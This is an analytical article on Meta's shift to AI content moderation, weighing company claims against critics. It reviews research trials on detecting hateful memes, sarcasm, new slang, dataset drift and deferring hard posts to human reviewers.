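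Meta announced that, in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and Meta says they can adapt to slang, code words and emoji meanings that change quickly. This ability to adapt matters most for coded memes, but the announcement gives no test result for it. Its figures all concern solicitation, scams, impersonation and similar abuse, not hate speech.

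In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". According to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said that the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't, and that users find it harder than before to get a mistake fixed. The employees also described "skeleton teams". Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff left, but *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), an article from the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, reports that some groups lost half or two-thirds. The worst-hit teams may therefore have lost anywhere from half to two-thirds of their staff.

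Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both sides could be right. Here is an invented example in which AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on memes and sarcasm:

| Mistakes in the same sample | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain posts | 900 | 670 |
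| Memes and sarcasm | 100 | 200 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 870 |

Meta's statement does not break the results down by memes, sarcasm, language or the age of the content, so it can't rule out this pattern. The employees' account can't establish it either, because they gave no counts. They hear mostly about the cases that go wrong, and they had seen colleagues lose their jobs to the system they were describing. But they also see difficult appeals that don't show up in an average, and the errors they describe are the ones to expect from controlled tests.

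The two percentages are also relative, so they don't show how accurate either the reviewers or the AI are. If reviewers correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 100, the changes that Meta reports would mean that AI correctly removed 1,100 and wrongly removed 87, raising precision from 91% to 93%. If the reviewers had wrongly removed 1,000 posts instead, the same changes would raise precision from 50% to 56%, and Meta's claim would still be true.

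The November averages are also much more modest than the March result for sexual solicitation. Meta presumably chose its most impressive tests for the announcement, as companies normally do, which is a reason not to assume similar results for other kinds of content.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, was cautious from the start. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also wrote that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and urged Meta to publish its test results.

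On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board announced research on how the industry should use language models for moderation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The Board has taken public comments and aims to produce guidance that protects free expression and reduces harm.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, submitted a comment focused on hate that filters miss. The group accepts that language models could review more posts, explain decisions better and free human moderators for complex cases. But it is concerned about whether the models can recognise coded language, jokes and disclaimers that make hate look harmless. It also asks whether they can enforce the rules in usernames, comments and audio, and apply them equally to accounts with large followings.

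One of its examples combines most of the difficulties in this field. An AI-generated Instagram video shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the overlaid text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because the word sounds like "juice". OCR software may drop or garble the emoji, and even a perfect transcript would contain only the number and the emoji. The example shows that such posts exist on Instagram, but not how many Meta's systems catch.

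The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, worries more about posts that filters wrongly remove. York and McSherry (2026) set out its position in July 2026, before the Board's call, in the two posts of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. They acknowledge that automation can spare moderators disturbing material and might become more accurate, though in their words "the jury is still out". They want automated tools to help human moderators rather than replace them, with regular audits for bias and appeals decided by people. They also oppose laws that would in effect force platforms to automate.

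EFF supports its case with a leaked Meta figure: algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, since Meta can hardly have deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. That precision would be terrible, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary Arabic posts the algorithms removed. The figure is also several years old and predates the current systems.

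CyberWell and EFF have different concerns, but both say that context is hard for automated systems and both see a role for human moderators. To judge Meta, CyberWell would need to know the share of coded hate that Meta's systems catch, while EFF would need the share of harmless jokes, counterspeech and minority-language posts that Meta removes. A system could improve on one measure by getting worse on the other, so Meta would have to publish both for the same system at the same threshold.

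### Missing denominators and changing rules

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. On 200 billion posts, 0.1% is 200 million. The figure doesn't show what share of Meta's removals were mistakes, because the denominator is everything people posted, most of which no filter would act on. If Meta removed 1% of all content, up to a tenth of its removals could have been mistakes, and if it removed 0.2%, up to half could have been.

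Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise could reflect the new AI systems, but it could also be because more people had heard of the group and reported their cases, or because political events led to more takedowns of every kind. The totals also don't show how many takedowns were mistakes, or whether a person or a machine made the decision.

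Estimates based on human review can drift too. Meta estimates how common rule-breaking content is by having reviewers label samples. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The toxicity series from Perspective also shifted because of a change in how toxicity was measured.

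Meta plans to use AI for these estimates too, starting with its next reports. This could make them more consistent, but the measuring tool would change at the same time as the enforcement systems. If both systems miss the same coded memes, those memes will be missing from both the removal counts and the estimate of what remains. To detect this, people would have to keep labelling part of the sample.

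Rule changes also make it harder to compare accuracy over time. Meta said in March that its new AI would not alter its Community Standards, but it announced a separate policy update in its integrity report that month. Under the update, Meta removes QAnon and Antifa content when it comes with signals of a threat. The correct label for a QAnon meme with no such signal could therefore differ before and after the update, even though the picture and words are the same. To find out whether enforcement has become more accurate, Meta would have to have people label one sample of posts under the new rule, then score both the old and new decisions against those labels.

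## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to fix these failures by changing the training data, giving the classifier more information when it decides, or passing hard cases to people. In the two main trials for text in images, both described above, the adapter for garbled captions lowered accuracy overall, while a model that scores picture and caption separately handled missing transcripts much better.

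Nearly every trial addresses a single type of failure. The meme trials below do not cover sarcasm or change over time, and the trials on sarcasm and new words use only text. RepMD comes closest to an exception because it used memes split by date, but its prompt supplied each caption as text, so the model did not have to read it from the image.

### Neutral versions of hateful memes

Adding harmless memes with similar pictures to the training data should weaken shortcuts such as flagging any picture of a Muslim. Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, generated 2,479 such memes from the Hateful Memes collection:

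1. A vision-language model described each picture without its caption.
2. A language model judged the caption and the description separately. The team kept a meme only if the caption was hateful and the description harmless.
3. GPT-4o mini rewrote the caption to be neutral or positive, keeping any mention of the targeted group.
4. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a new meme from the description and the new caption.

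The second step excludes the memes that most need a neutral counterpart. A hateful meme built like the skunk one would not qualify, because its caption is harmless on its own. The last step also replaces the picture, so the pairs match less closely than a meme and its benign confounder. Of 200 new memes that people checked, seven had no caption.

The team fine-tuned ten models with and without the new memes. Nine of them scored higher with the new memes on weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, weighted by how common each is. The best model rose from 69.6 to 71.3 out of 100, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points on each score. Adding the new memes made the training set 16% larger, and the study had no control set of equal size, so extra data of any kind might have raised the scores as much.

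Some of the larger gains mean little. RoBERTa's F1 rose from 47.2 to 52.5, but its accuracy fell from 58.9% to 57.1%. A small untrained model in the same study had an accuracy of 58.7% and an F1 of 43.6, about what a model would score by giving every meme the more common label. RoBERTa started only slightly above that level, so it may mainly have learned from the new memes to use both labels. Even with the extra training data, seven of the ten models were no more accurate than the untrained one.

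Singh and colleagues report results only for Hateful Memes, so the gains may not carry over to other collections. They also don't report separate error rates for hateful and harmless memes, or how often a model correctly classifies both a hateful meme and its neutral counterpart. However, the method takes little computation to run, since all the extra work happens before training.

### Explaining before deciding

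In two of the irony studies, models gave their verdicts before explaining them. Explaining first doesn't necessarily help. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, fine-tuned a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the Hateful Memes dataset. Its macro-F1 was 75.0 when it answered directly and 74.5 when it explained first. For a smaller version of the model, explaining first lowered the score from 71.9 to 62.3.

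Their remedy is to train the explanations too, with reinforcement learning. The model writes several explanations and verdicts for the same meme, and training makes the ones that earn an above-average reward more likely. The team added three things to this basic recipe:

| Training | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 74.5 |
| Plus a written policy during warm-up | 75.8 |
| Plus detailed labels before yes-or-no verdicts | 78.4 |
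| Plus a reward for well-placed confidence | 81.1 |

In the warm-up, the model gets a list of definitions, such as what counts as dehumanising a group, and learns to name the type of attack or the target. Reinforcement learning then starts with these detailed labels and introduces the simpler question of whether a meme is hateful only halfway through.

The last addition depends on how sure the model is once it has written its explanation. If p(d) is the probability that it then gives to verdict d, its uncertainty is the entropy

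H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d).

A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.2. The model gets the full bonus if H is at most 0.1 (about 99% sure) and none if H is 0.5 or more (89% sure or less). The model loses 0.05 for a wrong verdict if it was very sure, but gets a bonus if it was unsure. It should therefore learn to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

The final score is 6 points above direct fine-tuning but only 0.9 above RA-HMD, the best earlier system. With 1,000 test memes, a 0.9-point difference could easily be chance. The lead over RA-HMD was about as small on MAMI, the misogyny collection (82.3 against 81.0), and on PrideMM (78.7 against 77.8), though a small lead on all three collections is better evidence than a lead on one. The gain over direct fine-tuning was larger for naming the type of attack, where F1 rose from 64.7 to 75.6.

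Mei and colleagues chose ExPO-HM's reward settings on Hateful Memes and kept them for the other two collections, so the method is not tuned to one benchmark. But they trained a new model on each collection and didn't test it on the others. RA-HMD also does well on these collections but did badly on unfamiliar types of meme in the RepMD trials, and ExPO-HM could have the same weakness.

Training took about four hours on eight high-end graphics processors and required memes with detailed labels. Each verdict also takes longer, because the model writes an explanation first. The paper doesn't report precision and recall, so the number of false positives is unknown. People rated the helpfulness of the explanations at 2.2 out of 4, up from 1.6 with the basic recipe. On that scale, a 2 means a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits.

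### Learning sarcasm first

Labelled examples of implicit hate are scarce, but labelled sarcasm is plentiful because some Reddit users mark their own sarcastic comments. In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) trained a BERT-based classifier in three stages, first to recognise sarcasm in about 104,000 Reddit comments, then hate in about 21,000 tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, and finally hate in part of ETHOS, a set of 998 online comments.

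The most relevant test used only the implicit hate from the corpus:

| | Without sarcasm training | With sarcasm training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.504 | 0.592 |
| Recall | 0.729 | 0.661 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.699 |

For every 100 implicitly hateful tweets, the classifier would catch 66 instead of 73 and wrongly flag about 46 harmless tweets instead of 72. A platform worried about wrongful removals might prefer that result. But AUROC barely changed, so the classifier became only slightly better at ranking hateful tweets above harmless ones. Raising the original classifier's threshold might have had much the same effect.

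The paper reports an F1 of 0.596 both with and without sarcasm training. The precision and recall in the second column give an F1 of about 0.62, so one of the published figures must be wrong, but the gain from sarcasm training is small either way.

The results on ETHOS look much better, with F1 rising from 0.756 to 0.816 and AUROC from 0.732 to 0.810. However, the paper's sample sizes show that the classifier with sarcasm training was also trained on 21,000 tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, while the other was trained only on ETHOS. Those extra tweets may explain the whole improvement. A fair control would be trained on the same tweets and an equal number of Reddit comments without sarcasm labels.

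Neither test separates sarcastic hate from other hate, so the study can't show whether the classifier got better at sarcasm in particular. A test set built like SarcasTraps would show this.

### Looking up new words

Some Chinese internet users call people "Android" to mean that they are low-class, by contrast with owners of Apple phones. A model trained before such a usage spread can't have learned it, but a web search may explain it. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SeTox, a system in which a language model reads a sentence, picks out an unclear term, searches for it on Google, and uses the results to judge whether the sentence is toxic and explain why.

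The researchers compiled a lexicon of 974 harmless-looking terms with a toxic meaning. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,595 sentences, including 511 with harmless new slang so that the model wouldn't flag every unfamiliar word. The test set had 490 toxic and 134 harmless sentences. The table shows the share of toxic sentences that each model flagged, split by whether the original Qwen model could explain the term.

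| Model | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 71% | 52% |
| Trained without search | 91% | 85% |
| SeTox, trained with search | 92% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview, no search | 92% | 92% |

Search helped on unknown terms, as intended, but it contributed only 9 of the 42 points gained there, and training contributed the other 33. Without search, the model sometimes guessed the right verdict. For example, it flagged a pun that means "mentally ill" but explained it as a remark about someone being emotionally cold.

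The published accuracy implies that SeTox wrongly flagged 2 of the 134 harmless sentences and Gemini flagged 4. SeTox also did as well as the original model on ordinary toxic language.

The terms in the test seem to have been new to SeTox. The 484 toxic training sentences and 490 toxic test sentences add up to the 974 terms in the lexicon, which suggests that each term appeared in only one of the two sets. But the sets were not split by date, and the way the terms were labelled also favoured search. The team decided which terms were toxic by giving a language model the top nine Google results for each, and people then reviewed the labels. SeTox could therefore consult much the same source that the labels came from.

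SeTox's searches also can't help with a new insult until somebody has explained it online and Google ranks that page highly. Cui and colleagues don't report how long the searches take or what they cost, and they leave memes to future work.

### Retraining when high-risk posts change

Looking up a word leaves the classifier itself unchanged. DriftGuard, the system by Xin and colleagues, retrains it when new posts differ from older ones in ways that matter for safety. It compares a batch of new posts with a reference batch and measures changes in five areas:

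1. Overall language: how much the frequencies of short character sequences differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is 0.30.
2. Attacks on identity groups: the rise in their share of posts (limit 0.5 percentage points) and in the average score for such attacks (limit 0.01).
3. Uncertainty: the rise in the average entropy of the classifier's verdicts (limit 0.03).
4. Predicted toxicity: the rise in the average toxicity score (limit 0.03) and in the share of posts flagged.
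5. Missed toxicity: the rise in the share of all posts that are toxic but not flagged (limit 0.5 percentage points).

Exceeding any one limit triggers an update, which has three steps:

1. DriftGuard selects 800 labelled posts. The targets are 280 toxic posts with the lowest toxicity scores, 200 likely misses that attack identity groups, 200 harmless posts with the highest scores, and 120 posts on which the classifier is least certain.
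2. It trains a small set of added weights on these posts and leaves most of the original model fixed.
3. It chooses a new threshold that catches at least 85% of toxic posts in a separate sample of new data.

The first trial split Civil Comments by date and tested on 6,500 comments from 2017. Overall language changed by only 0.08, but the share of identity attacks rose by 3.3 points and the share of missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 points. Xin and colleagues conclude that overall measures can miss dangerous changes.

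That conclusion depends on where they set the limit. In the second trial, they moved the classifier from one dataset to DynaHate, which contains hate speech collected to fool classifiers. Overall language changed by only 0.28, just below the limit of 0.30. The limit may be too high if it doesn't flag a change of dataset.

The monitor for missed toxicity, by contrast, can trigger retraining when the classifier works as well as before. If a classifier always catches 85% of toxic posts and their share rises from 10% to 20% of all posts, the share it misses doubles from 1.5% to 3% of all posts, which would trigger retraining. Neither trial includes a period without any real change, so the rate of needless updates is unknown.

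The next table compares DriftGuard without an update and after an update on 800 randomly chosen posts, half of them toxic. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| | Civil Comments: toxic posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | DynaHate: toxic posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 85% | 22% | 71% | 63% |
| Random update | 85% | 20% | 82% | 70% |
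| DriftGuard update | 88% | 21% | 85% | 71% |

These rates assume that all three classifiers were tested on the same posts. The paper's figure for toxic posts missed by the random update is probably a mistake. It suggests a different test set, but the update's accuracy, recall and macro-F1 on Civil Comments are consistent with one in which half the posts were toxic, as they were for the other two classifiers.

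On Civil Comments, DriftGuard caught 3 percentage points more of the toxic posts without raising more false alarms, a modest improvement on newer text. The classifier would still be hard to use on its own, because if 5% of posts were toxic, only about 18% of the posts it flagged would be toxic.

The gain on DynaHate is less convincing. Recall rose by 14 points, but false alarms rose by about 7, and the updated classifier flagged 71% of harmless posts. Both updated classifiers also got a new threshold chosen on DynaHate, while the original kept its old one. Lowering the original's threshold would also have raised its recall, so without a comparison against the original at a lower threshold, we can't tell how much of the gain came from retraining.

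Training on 800 posts takes little compute, but people must first label a larger pool to find toxic posts with low scores. In the DynaHate trial, that pool had 3,000 posts. Labelling takes time on a live platform, so the update may come after the new kind of abuse has spread.

### Rules that the classifier reads

A classifier that reads the written policy needs no new labels when a platform changes its rules. But in the *SingGuard* test with changing rules, about a quarter of the model's verdicts were wrong.

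ExPO-HM also uses a written policy, but its trial can't show whether editing a definition would change a verdict, because the definitions appear only during warm-up and stay the same for each collection.

In one case, SeTox correctly interpreted "calcium tablets" as code for gay films but judged the sentence safe. The researchers counted this as an error because distributing such films is illegal in China. A rule that mentioned the law might have changed the verdict, but a better search would not have, because SeTox had already decoded the term.

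A stricter test would show a model the same meme under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and count the pair only if the model gets both right. This works like a benign confounder, with the rule changed instead of the picture or caption. A model that ignored the policy would get half of the verdicts right but none of the pairs. Reporting results separately for rules that become stricter and rules that become looser would also show whether the model tends to flag too much or too little.

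### Passing uncertain posts to people

Some posts will remain hard for any classifier, and a platform can send those to human reviewers. In a method called learning to defer, a model learns when to do this. It passes a post on if the reviewer's chance of being right is at least as high as its own confidence in its best answer. For example, a classifier that is 80% sure about a post should defer to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, but not to the same reviewer at the end of a long shift, when their accuracy has dropped to 75%.

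Most versions of this method assume that reviewers never change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists that contradicts this. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues therefore added a memory to the model that tracks the cases so far and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. They tested it on about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy changed over runs of ten tweets. Accuracy was higher than with a model that deferred without regard to time, by 1.35 points for reviewers who steadily got worse, 1.33 for those who warmed up and then tired, and 0.88 for those who improved with practice. Final accuracy was between 92% and 94%.

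The simulated reviewers are much simpler than real moderators. Their accuracy depended only on a tweet's position in the run, so they were no less accurate on subtle sarcasm than on a slur. Real moderators probably struggle with some of the same posts as the classifier, in which case deferring helps least on the posts the classifier is most likely to get wrong. The reviewers also followed the same pattern in training and testing, so the trial doesn't show how well the model would adapt to an unfamiliar one.

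The team used real people's answers in a separate task, labelling ordinary pictures. The gains for the three annotators were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning each person's usual pattern. In the simulated version of that task, withholding all feedback about the annotator's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when accuracy suddenly dropped in a way not covered in training, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points.

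The method also ignores the cost of human review. Its training objective penalizes only wrong answers, so the method would send almost every post to a very accurate reviewer. A platform would have to add a penalty for each review, and probably different penalties for missed hate and wrongful removals, which the objective treats as equally bad. Checking whether a reviewer was right requires a second review, which takes more money and time, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the resulting records to monitor individual workers.

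The model can also keep withholding posts from a tired reviewer after the reviewer has recovered, because it learns about a reviewer's accuracy only from the posts it defers. The paper suggests deferring an occasional post to check, which would mean sometimes choosing the reviewer when the classifier seems more likely to be right.
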